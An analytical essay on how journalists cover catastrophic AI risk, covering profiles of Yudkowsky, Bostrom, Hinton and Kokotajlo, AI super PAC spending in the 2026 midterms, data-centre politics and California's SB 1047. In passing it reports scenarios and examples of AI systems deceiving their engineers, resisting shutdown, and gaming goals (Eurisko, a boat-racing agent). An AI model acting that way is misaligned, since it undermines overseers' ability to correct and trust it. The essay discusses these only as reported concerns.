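Marantz opens the profile in Grace's apartment, among air purifiers, stored food and an RNA testing machine. A friend of hers notices several books about death and mourning on the shelves, which turn out to have belonged to the landlord's late ex-wife. Marantz plays this for comedy, but it also shows the risk of describing people through their possessions, since the books briefly seemed to be evidence about Grace.

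Roose opens the Kokotajlo column with scenes from the forecast, in which Chinese spies steal AI secrets in 2027 and engineers find that their own models deceive them. He then assures readers that this is not a science-fiction screenplay, which invites the comparison. His profile of Yudkowsky begins with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%. Roose writes that he "didn't take it personally". Readers see the probability, and a joke about it, before they are given any reason for it.

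The headlines are more dramatic than the openings. The *Times* called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" and titled an interview with Kokotajlo "An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse". Editors usually write headlines, so the wording is weak evidence of what a reporter thinks.

### The blender and the hat

Khatchadourian's article reports that Bostrom avoids handshakes, wipes down restaurant silverware, chews nicotine gum and works in an office with fourteen lamps. Bostrom and his wife live mostly on opposite sides of the Atlantic and talk over Skype. At a lecture, Khatchadourian notices a band around Bostrom's ankle engraved with the contact details of a company that will freeze his body when he dies. The article is roughly 10,000 words long, so these details still leave plenty of room for Bostrom's argument.

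The balance is different in Marantz's article, which is as much about a social scene as an idea. Throughout, it describes group houses, nonexclusive relationships, Grace's eight-page online dating profile and an evening of communal cuddling. Grace is "a nervous smiler, an oversharer, a bit of a mumbler". The description of Kokotajlo is briefer, with a tan military-style jacket and a gaze out of the window. Metz doesn't mention Hinton's clothes or relationships. He describes Hinton in his Toronto dining room and recalls that Hinton left an American university because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, so even the biographical details are about expertise or conscience.

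In the reprinted text of his profile of Yudkowsky, Roose explains three of Yudkowsky's main ideas in about 130 words: that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, that a machine pursuing almost any goal could harm people in the process, and that AI could improve very suddenly. He uses about as many words to describe Yudkowsky's trimmed beard, his new cap (which replaced a golden top hat), an erotic novel withdrawn from Amazon, and a new relationship. Readers will probably remember the hat best, although Roose gives several hundred more words to objections and replies.

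Profiles can present even a researcher's estimated probability of catastrophe as a personal detail. Marantz introduces Yudkowsky by his beard, his fedora, his "petulant demeanor" and his p(doom) of 99%. Roose mentions Kokotajlo's estimate of 70% to show that some of the group's views are extreme. Neither writer explains how his subject reached the number. Yudkowsky now dislikes the practice of giving such estimates and told Roose that people should "stop making up these numbers".

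### How much of the argument gets through

Khatchadourian had room to build the argument from a real case. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament by fielding thousands of small, immobile, mostly expendable ships. Its opponents had the rules changed, but it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Bostrom asks what a far more capable system would do with an equally narrow goal. He thinks it might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off, with about as much regard for people as people have for ants. A reader might doubt that an advanced machine would fixate on one goal. Khatchadourian adds his own doubt, that Bostrom often gives his imagined machines "nearly divine abilities".

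Metz covers the same ground in three sentences late in his article. He reports that AI systems learn unexpected behaviour from their data, that people are starting to let them run code that the systems wrote themselves, and that Hinton fears autonomous weapons. He does not explain how unexpected behaviour could lead to a threat to humanity, so readers have to trust Hinton, whose authority the opening established.

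Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives dates. At a whiteboard, he gave Roose a sequence: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year, a superintelligent researcher by early 2028 at the latest, and general superintelligence soon afterwards. He is much vaguer about the outcome. Asked what happens if things go badly, he said, nonchalantly by Roose's account, that the sky might be full of pollution and the people dead, "something like that". Readers get almost nothing that connects the dated predictions about AI's abilities to this image of mass death.

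Marantz lets the believers argue among themselves. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, reduces the worry to two steps: people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than they are, and that seems dangerous. Josh Rosenberg, who runs a forecasting institute, asks whether intelligence is dangerous in itself, and Grace points out that mice do fine in a world with elephants. Marantz adds his own example. In 2016 an OpenAI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. This example introduces the problem much better than Crowley's two steps, because it shows how a goal can go wrong without malice in the machine.

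### Who gets to answer

The sceptics in Khatchadourian's profile mostly talk about timing. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called AI "eons away". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, accepted that the field would one day face Bostrom's questions but said that nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five to ten years. ChatGPT came out seven years later. The objection sounded sensible in 2015, and it gave readers a reason to put the subject aside without deciding whether Bostrom was right about control. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, refused to debate the subject, saying it was really religion. His response addressed the believers rather than their argument.

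A decade later Roose also quoted the head of the Allen Institute, by then Ali Farhadi, who said that *AI 2027* did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Farhadi may well be right, but he doesn't specify in the quotation which step lacks evidence. Roose's own objection is more useful because people can check it as AI develops. He doubts that an AI which becomes superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence.

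In his profile of Yudkowsky, Roose is the only one who answers him. Roose discloses a p(doom) of 5% to 10%, calls it "vibes-based", and says that he does not consider AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) a lost cause. Stating this view himself is more candid than quoting a professor who shares it, but no alignment researcher explains why Yudkowsky might be wrong. When Roose brings up progress in studying the inner workings of AI models, Yudkowsky asks whether recent discoveries have changed physicists' minds about rocks falling off cliffs. Whether that is a good reply depends on what the researchers have found, which Roose does not describe.

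Profiles usually describe the homes, childhoods and clothes of people who warn of catastrophe, but identify those who doubt the warnings only by their jobs. Roose, for example, does not describe what Farhadi was wearing, or discuss whether running an AI laboratory might affect someone's view of AI's dangers. Khatchadourian comes closest to raising that question when he remarks that people who see no problem with AI "tend to work in artificial intelligence", though that could indicate expertise as easily as self-interest. Marantz is the exception. He gives the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, the same treatment as everyone else, mentioning that one had been living with his mother in Michigan.

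### Professors and dropouts

Hinton's warning was news because he had changed his mind. Metz could write about a man who built the technology and partly regretted it, without relying on colorful details about his appearance. Yoshua Bengio also describes changing his mind. He told Marantz that for decades he had thought the danger was about as likely as an asteroid strike, a fraction of a fraction of a percent, until ChatGPT made him wonder whether it was more like ten percent.

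Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade and has given the same warning for about twenty years, so repeating it isn't news, and a writer has to find interest elsewhere. He also has a conversion story. As a teenager he expected AI to be "great fun for everyone forever", and he co-founded an institute to speed up its development before he studied the dangers and decided he had been wrong. But that was long before newspapers took an interest. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came out of the Extropians, an online circle of futurists, but Bostrom had a post at Oxford, and Khatchadourian's article profiles him. The article leaves Yudkowsky unnamed, calling him a "former member of the Extropian discussion group".

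Hinton also appears in that article. At a meeting in London in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. In 2023 he told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off or more, but no longer did. His switch "from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer", in Metz's phrase, was mainly a change in his timeline, because he had doubted for years that people could control such a machine.

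Few people know more than Hinton about how neural networks learn, yet he misjudged how fast they would improve. His Turing Award is a good reason to listen to his account of what these systems are doing, but a weaker reason to accept his forecast of what governments, companies and future machines will do. Still, credentials affect how much attention a warning gets. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, thought that Jacob Coxon's resignation had such an impact in September 2026 partly because Coxon had spent three years training advanced models.

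Reporters can misjudge a credentialed person's motives too. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* quotes Hinton's complaint on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google so he could criticize it, when he had left so he could talk freely about AI's dangers. Hinton added that Google had acted responsibly, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. Metz had given the correct reason near the top of his article. The implication probably came from a later sentence, in which Hinton said he had not wanted to publicly criticize Google or other companies until he had quit.

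### Without a reporter in between

Some researchers who warn of catastrophe have written their own accounts. Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, appeared in March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. He predicted that "everyone will die" if development continued, and called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of the large computer clusters that train advanced AI, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries would have to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

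People have associated him with that phrase ever since. Roose paraphrases it as a readiness to bomb data centres in countries that break international agreements. This is close, but the essay also included countries that had never joined the agreement. The essay states a problem, a cause and a very specific remedy, all more explicitly than any of the five profiles. It is also surprisingly personal, given that Yudkowsky wants readers to ignore personalities. Near the end, he imagines himself and his partner holding each other in relief because a child they know might now live.

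In October 2026, *TIME* published a comparable essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, well short of near-certainty. An essay leaves out the smoothies and jackets described in profiles, but it also has no reporter to ask the researcher awkward questions.

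A published interview gives researchers some room to qualify their own forecasts. When Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *Times* in May 2025, Kokotajlo could say that the forecast was one scenario among many and that his best guess had moved to 2028. Douthat congratulated him on the "extra year of human civilization". Roose's column six weeks earlier included the qualifiers "2027 or so" and "if current trends hold", which are accurate but easier to skim past.

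Introductions to interviews tend to reuse old biography. Levy's 2026 *WIRED* interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, introduces Bostrom as the leader of the Future of Humanity Institute, at least in the version one website reposted. The institute closed in April 2024, according to Bostrom's *Media resources and contact information*. *The Misfit Prodigy*, which recounts the closure, reuses a scene from the 2015 profile in which the teenage Bostrom reads German philosophy in a forest clearing. Unflattering details also get repeated. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reported Bostrom's latest views on AI and reminded readers of a racist email he sent in the 1990s.

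### Judging the person or the claim

Critics of this kind of coverage say that it invites readers to judge the person instead of the claim. What Yudkowsky wears on his head has no bearing on whether intelligence brings benevolence with it. Clara Collier, who edits a magazine popular with AI-safety researchers, made a similar point to Marantz about the accelerationists' mockery. She cheerfully conceded that the insults were fair but said they were "not necessarily an argument proving us wrong".

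Profiles that dwell on researchers' eccentricity might harm the field as well as being unfair to a few individuals. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had done little serious work on the subject partly because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" futurists. If he is right, such profiles could drive off cautious people and leave the field to those who do not mind looking odd, which would give journalists more eccentric researchers to profile.

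Writers can easily focus on the same people's arguments instead. A review of Yudkowsky's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the "prophet of doom" label and then turns to what the book is trying to explain. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, a sceptic, began a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016) by saying that so many people took the scenario seriously that "we have to take *them* seriously". He then set out Bostrom's premises one at a time to attack them.

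Yet Cegłowski also gave one of the better defences of looking at the people who make an argument. Later in the talk he distinguished an inside argument, which concerns the merits of the premises, from an outside argument, which concerns who holds the belief and what it does to them. A clever enough case can persuade listeners who cannot find its flaw, and the outside argument may then be their only protection. Most newspaper readers cannot check whether a training method gives an AI hidden goals, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who say it might.

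Some personal facts in profiles are evidence of how independent someone's judgment is, most clearly when money is involved. Marantz reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded nearly every AI-safety initiative, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat, while the foundation's head was engaged to an OpenAI employee. That engagement would normally be a private matter, but it is relevant to how independently the foundation judged OpenAI.

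Shared houses matter for a similar reason. Ten people who warn of catastrophe give a reader something like ten opinions if they reached their views separately, but closer to one or two if they all read the same blog, lived together and worked for one another. The early staff of AI Impacts included two of the six roommates of Grace and her co-founder, and the group went on to run a widely cited survey of what AI researchers believe. The survey may be sound, since the answers came from outside the circle. But Marantz's details help show why agreement within the circle should not count for much. They also suggest a reason, apart from prestige, to give extra weight to Hinton and Bengio, who became worried late and say that the machines' progress persuaded them.

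Some coverage includes evidence that these researchers are sincere. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who runs a safety nonprofit, turned down jobs in the industry and told Marantz that he saw no point in making a lot of money "if we blow up the world". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* reports that Yudkowsky's institute does not match its employees' retirement contributions. These details make it hard to believe that the warning is only a sales tactic, at least from these people, but they don't show that it is correct.

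Attacks on motive have the same limit. The Truthdig article argues that Yudkowsky and his co-author do not really care whether the human species goes extinct and are not opposed to building superintelligence eventually. If this is right, it is a good reason to be wary of the future they want, but their motives can't settle whether a machine built with today's methods would kill everyone.

Bostrom's case is an argument against leaving private life out of profiles altogether. In 2015 Khatchadourian treated Bostrom's ankle band, which looked like mere colour at the time, as part of a longing for immortality that he found throughout Bostrom's writing. A friend from graduate school told him that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of his "desire to live forever, basically". In the paper that Levy discusses, Bostrom argues that a small chance of AI annihilating everyone might be worth taking,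 because advanced AI could free humanity from "its universal death sentence". Readers who remembered the band would have been less surprised by the paper than those who had read only his warnings. The argument still has to be judged on its merits, but the biography explains why he finds that trade attractive.

The most useful personal fact about a forecaster is whether their earlier forecasts came true, but the profiles include little about this. Roose writes that Yudkowsky once predicted with "mathematical precision" how long superhuman AI would take, but does not give the predicted date. He also writes that a number of Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021 "proved prescient", but does not name any of them.

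Kokotajlo's allies also led with the person, but they gave particulars. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, began *Introducing AI 2027* with the 2021 predictions. He said that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then retracted the claim and listed some misses, such as predicting American limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024 when they came in late 2022. *AI 2027* lists the hits, including those export controls and training runs costing $100 million, and makes concrete predictions with the stated aim of letting people judge years later who was right. It also cites the *Times* piece among his credentials. None of this proves that he is right about extinction, which is a much bigger step than predicting chip policy. But Roose could have reported two hits and a miss in little more space than he used to describe the jacket, and this would have given readers some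 idea of how far to trust Kokotajlo.

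## How do reporters cover AI risk in election campaigns?

An election gives reporters a public decision with a set date, which most of the profiles lacked. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, they wrote mainly about who was paying for AI-related advertisements and, from the summer onwards, about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe motivated some of the spending, but people who followed the campaign through these stories could easily have missed it.

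### Who spent what

Most of the money went through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. A super PAC cannot contribute to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the filings.

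Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that other large donations came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman, who is married to him. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported for the Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

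Each network has an arm for each party, with names that reveal little. Leading the Future works through Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First works through Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, one of the smaller groups, says it has support from current and former OpenAI employees and spent $285,000 on one New York primary, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

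In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, combined it with FEC filings in a race-by-race account for Fortune, from which most of these results come:

| Contest | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
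| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and Building the Future, a pro-data-centre super PAC, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida's 25th District | Defending Our Values, $857,426 for Scott Singer (R); Think Big, $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
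| Montana's 1st District | American Mission, $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values, $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In Florida the safety-minded network backed the Republican and the industry network backed the Democrat, so party did not predict a candidate's position on AI. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Republicans who received no AI money also lost.

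Sledge also found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge and campaign-finance observers attributed this pattern to the networks having noticed how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

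### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old New York state assemblyman who once worked for the data-analysis company Palantir, co-sponsored the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that the party's nominee would probably win. The other candidates included Lasher, also an assemblyman; George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who had become a critic of Donald Trump; and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy.

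Leading the Future quickly targeted Bores. In an early advertisement, its allies argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This is a policy argument that an opponent could answer, but it is about the burden of regulation, and a voter could accept or reject it without considering whether AI is dangerous.

Advertisements in other races often avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a commercial from American Mission that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The commercial did not explicitly mention AI, and the closest it came was praising technology investment in Texas as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, and Gober won the nomination. The Nigerian site News Times (2026) carried an American story that called the wording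 of such advertisements so generic that AI might have written it.

Early campaign coverage mentioned catastrophe. When Leading the Future launched, the *Washington Post* reported that it aimed to quash a debate within the technology industry about "the risk of artificial intelligence overpowering humanity", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. By the following summer, reporters were focusing on a different conflict. In The Nation, Nichols (2026), *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, noted that the *New York Times* called the Manhattan race an "AI Proxy Fight" and the *Wall Street Journal* called it part of "a Bitter AI War".

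The day before the vote, NPR published a long story, which Michigan Public also carried as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The story is careful and informative about money. It reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and that a crypto investor had spent nearly $2 million backing Bores through a separate super PAC. It also reports how much the AI companies were paying lobbyists. It gives the RAISE Act half a sentence, saying that the law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. It does not explain what counts as an incident, so a reader can't tell whether the law is about offensive chatbot replies or help with biological weapons.

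The NPR story does not mention extinction or catastrophe. Its closest reference is the phrase "the safety of powerful AI models", which ends a list of public concerns that starts with jobs. The five people it quotes know a good deal between them about campaign finance, technology policy and lobbying, but none is an AI researcher. The story does not quote Bores or any of his opponents, and it never mentions Lasher, who won.

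The war metaphor also made the sides look further apart than they were. A CNBC story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduced described the networks' policy differences as "far more nuanced than 'pro' or 'anti' regulation", since both support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. Stan pointed out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue had at least two candidates to compare. A paragraph on how Lasher's position differed from Bores's would have helped them more than another spending total.

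Some coverage of the spending was also misleading. On the morning of the primary, the New Republic published *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), with a headline that ended "to Tank This NY Democrat". Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat Bores, but Public First, with money from people in the same industry, spent nearly twice as much to elect him.

Bores came second. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed "the role of big tech in elections" among the issues that divided the party, but its first takeaway was Mayor Zohran Mamdani's success in three other contests. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and one commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result. That is a guess, but the result is hard to interpret,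 because more AI money supported Bores than opposed him and he lost to someone who agreed that AI safety mattered.

Bores told the Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). NPR had already observed that the flood of advertisements seemed mainly to have raised his profile. This would be an unusual case of agenda-setting, because the group wanted less attention to AI regulation and paid for more of it. The added attention may not have taught voters what the RAISE Act was meant to prevent.

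### Data centres

By August the New York race was over and campaign reporters had found a better AI story in data centres. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporting the backlash*, published the day after the election, found that the midterms had pushed data centres to "center stage". Journalists investigated how the centres affected people nearby and asked residents how the projects would affect their votes. A year earlier, mostly trade publications such as *Data Center Dynamics* had covered land deals for data centres. In 2023 the real estate section of the *New York Times* ran a story by Miranda Spivack about technology companies' search for land.

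Spivack told the magazine that interest began locally and spread to larger news organisations and politicians as they heard about fights in one community after another. The number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August 2026, so many places faced the same question at once. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

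Both parties campaigned against data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley", and that the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary in Wyoming after promising to "stop data centers". Democrats used the nicknames "Data Center Donalds" in Florida and "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina. Stan's article reported that 40 of 41 local ballot measures that November went against data centres.

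Data centres suited campaign reporters better than catastrophe did because reporters can visit and film them, which they cannot do with an AI system's hidden goal. Evan Simon of *Floodlight*, a small climate newsroom, flew a thermal drone beside a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, to document the gas plant that powers it. Reporters can also easily find neighbours with a specific grievance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) opens with two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, who planned to vote on data centres above all else. Voters see the price of electricity on their monthly bills. And a council or a governor can refuse a permit, so a candidate can promise something specific and a reporter can check later whether it happened.

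Job losses are easier to cover as a campaign story than extinction risk. Some people have already lost work and can describe it, and each district has its own employers. Extinction would affect everybody, so no district has a special stake in it. Its probability in any one congressional term may be small, or at least nobody can measure it, while the damage would be total. Editors covering a campaign have no obvious reason to report on such a risk until a candidate makes it an issue.

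That obstacle can be overcome. In 1982, campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons put the question on the ballot in several American states and won in most of them, although nuclear war was just as hypothetical and no state could stop it. The vote gave local reporters something to cover. A ballot measure on testing the most powerful AI systems might do the same, and both sides would at least have to explain themselves to people who don't follow the subject.

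Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use disputes over data centres as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on "jobs and daily life". A moratorium on data centres would also slow the training of larger systems, which is a small part of what Yudkowsky asked for in *TIME*, so a person worried about extinction and a person worried about the water supply might vote the same way. A reporter who attributed the vote to water and power bills would then miss one of the reasons for it, but treating it as a verdict on superintelligence would be much less accurate.

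Reporters were quick to draw broader conclusions after the election. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, concluded that people hate data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, linked anger about them to Democratic victories. The ballot measures are strong evidence for the first claim because they were only about data centres. The second claim is less certain because voters choose a senator for many reasons, and Republicans had also campaigned against data centres.

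### Six stories and four questions

The table uses the four reading questions to show what this kind of coverage includes. It covers the five articles on the money and the Bores race, and adds Connecticut Public's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), an NPR report that begins at a rally held by Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. The third and fourth columns are about the warning of catastrophe. The answers describe each story's opening section, where reporters put what they think matters most, except for the Michigan Public story, which the table covers in full.

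| Story | What prompted it? | Is the warning testable as stated? | Who answers it? | Which public decision does it name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols, June | A coming primary | No; the fear it mentions is of losing jobs | Nobody; rival candidates have other issues | A House seat; regulation in general |
| Michigan Public, June | A coming primary and the spending on it | No; "safety" is one item in a list | Nobody | The RAISE Act, in half a sentence; stalled federal legislation |
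| Connecticut Public, August | A rally at a data-centre site | No; the subject is construction | Nobody | A halt to approvals until federal rules exist |
| Sledge, October | Campaign-finance records | No; a critic mentions it in passing | Nobody | Regulation in general |
| Sataua, November | Election results | No; one side wants "stronger AI safeguards" | Nobody | The RAISE Act, by name only |
| Stan, November | Election results | No | Nobody | A national rulebook; ballot measures on data centres |

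The warning that AI could kill everyone goes unanswered because nobody has stated it. In Sledge's article, it comes up when Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, complains about AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Readers who already know the argument will recognise it, but others will probably take the remark for exasperation. The case made by sceptics such as LeCun is missing as well.

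Judging by the last column, these stories did better than the profiles, several of which named no decision at all. But naming a law does little to help voters who don't know what is in it. Six stories are too few to estimate a rate for campaign coverage as a whole, and local television, which many voters rely on, may have done better or worse.

### Why reporters follow the money

Campaign reporters focused on the horse race more than policy long before AI became an issue. In *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election*, the Harvard political scientist Thomas Patterson found that the horse race took up 42% of the coverage in major American outlets, and policy 10%. Audiences seem to like horse-race coverage. For *Consumer Demand for Election News* (2004), Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave voters a CD of election reports before the 2000 presidential election and tracked which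 ones they opened. Reports about strategy were much more popular than reports about the candidates' positions.

The AI super PACs made reporters' habit of covering the race instead of the policy especially convenient. FEC filings are free, arrive on a schedule and contain new numbers, which adds to the reasons Aalberg and colleagues gave for this habit.

The main objection is that voters learn who is paying but not what the dispute is about. Alon Zoizner's *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that strategy coverage makes people more cynical and leaves them knowing less about the issues. That cynicism could be especially damaging on AI. If reporters present every safety proposal as a move by Anthropic against OpenAI, readers have good reason to conclude that claims of danger are a sales pitch, without hearing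 the argument they would need to judge those claims.

There are also good reasons to report on who funds candidates. Viewers could not tell from the text of Gober's advertisement that AI investors wanted him in Congress, and could learn this only from a reporter who traced the money. Readers can also verify a candidate's funding, unlike a p(doom). Funding reveals donors' interests too, since people do not normally spend $25 million on an election unless they expect the result to matter to them.

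Good reporting on campaign strategy can also correct strategists' claims. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) challenged a boast by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI ones, that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. That record is useful to members of Congress who fear such groups because they supposedly never lose.

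The records are incomplete. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg on a complaint alleging that American Mission and Think Big had hidden the recipients of over 90% of their spending behind newly formed Delaware companies. Public First's affiliated nonprofit does not disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own gift. So reporters can usually verify that a network spent the money, but not always who gave it or who received it.

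On balance, the spending stories were worth writing, and their weakness is mostly what they leave out. NPR spent paragraphs on lobbying budgets and could have added two sentences explaining what the RAISE Act's supporters fear and why opponents think the law won't help.

Elections outside the United States do not always lend themselves to the proxy-war story. Before Britain's general election of July 2024, Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, so reporters had a policy to examine. British law bans paid political advertising on television and caps what parties and outside campaigners can spend, so no group could spend on the scale of Leading the Future. This suggests that the proxy-war story arose partly from American campaign-finance law as well as from the habits of American journalists, though it doesn't show that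 British reporters explained the pledge any better.

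## How do reporters cover laws and lobbying on catastrophic AI risk?

Reporters covering a bill can work from a text, which they don't have when they write profiles or cover campaigns. The text has to define the catastrophe the bill is meant to prevent in words that a court could apply, so anyone can check a news story against it. Stories about AI laws between 2023 and 2026 often got the provisions roughly right but left out the reasons for them. Leaving out the reasons became easier once governors, presidents and prime ministers had taken positions, because a disagreement between officials is news whether or not the danger is real.

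### The advisers in Washington

In September 2023 two US senators proposed requiring companies to get a federal licence to develop the most powerful AI models. The next month, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported for Politico on who was advising Congress about such ideas. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship.

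In Entman's terms, the story's problem is undue influence, its cause is billionaires' money, and its judgment is that outsiders have got inside the government. Concern about catastrophe appears as the interest that the money serves, as low taxes might in a story about oil lobbyists.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, whose founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American, a magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of control but a weaker one to the charge of influence, since a funder can shape policy by deciding which programmes exist. The Washington Examiner's *Effective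 Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy.

Other outlets made the accusation stronger as they repeated it. Politico's headline had already overstated the fellows' influence, since a dozen or so advisers would struggle to take over a city where Congress alone employs more than 10,000 people. Days later, Lazzaro (2023) told Fortune's readers that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence", although it listed the grants on its own website. The New American described the network as having tentacles.

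Readers who accept this frame need to know who pays the advisers, but not what the advisers changed in a bill or whether a licence would make a dangerous system less likely. The best objection in the coverage was to licensing itself. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only a few large companies could meet the conditions for a licence, so licensing would entrench them. She thought this was why Open Philanthropy wanted licensing. Her point about entrenchment doesn't depend on who paid the advisers.

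The Examiner's later story raised the same suspicion about another policy, limits on selling advanced chips to China. It also noted that national security hawks, who have different funders, favoured those limits for their own reasons, so funding explains less of the support for them.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to AI models that took an enormous amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, developers of these models would have had to write and follow safety protocols, pass annual audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

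News stories usually explained the bill by describing what criminals could do with AI. Fortune (2024) introduced it as a measure against people using AI for "nefarious purposes, such as cyberattacks or to perfect biological weapons". ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, written for security professionals, listed cyberattacks on infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

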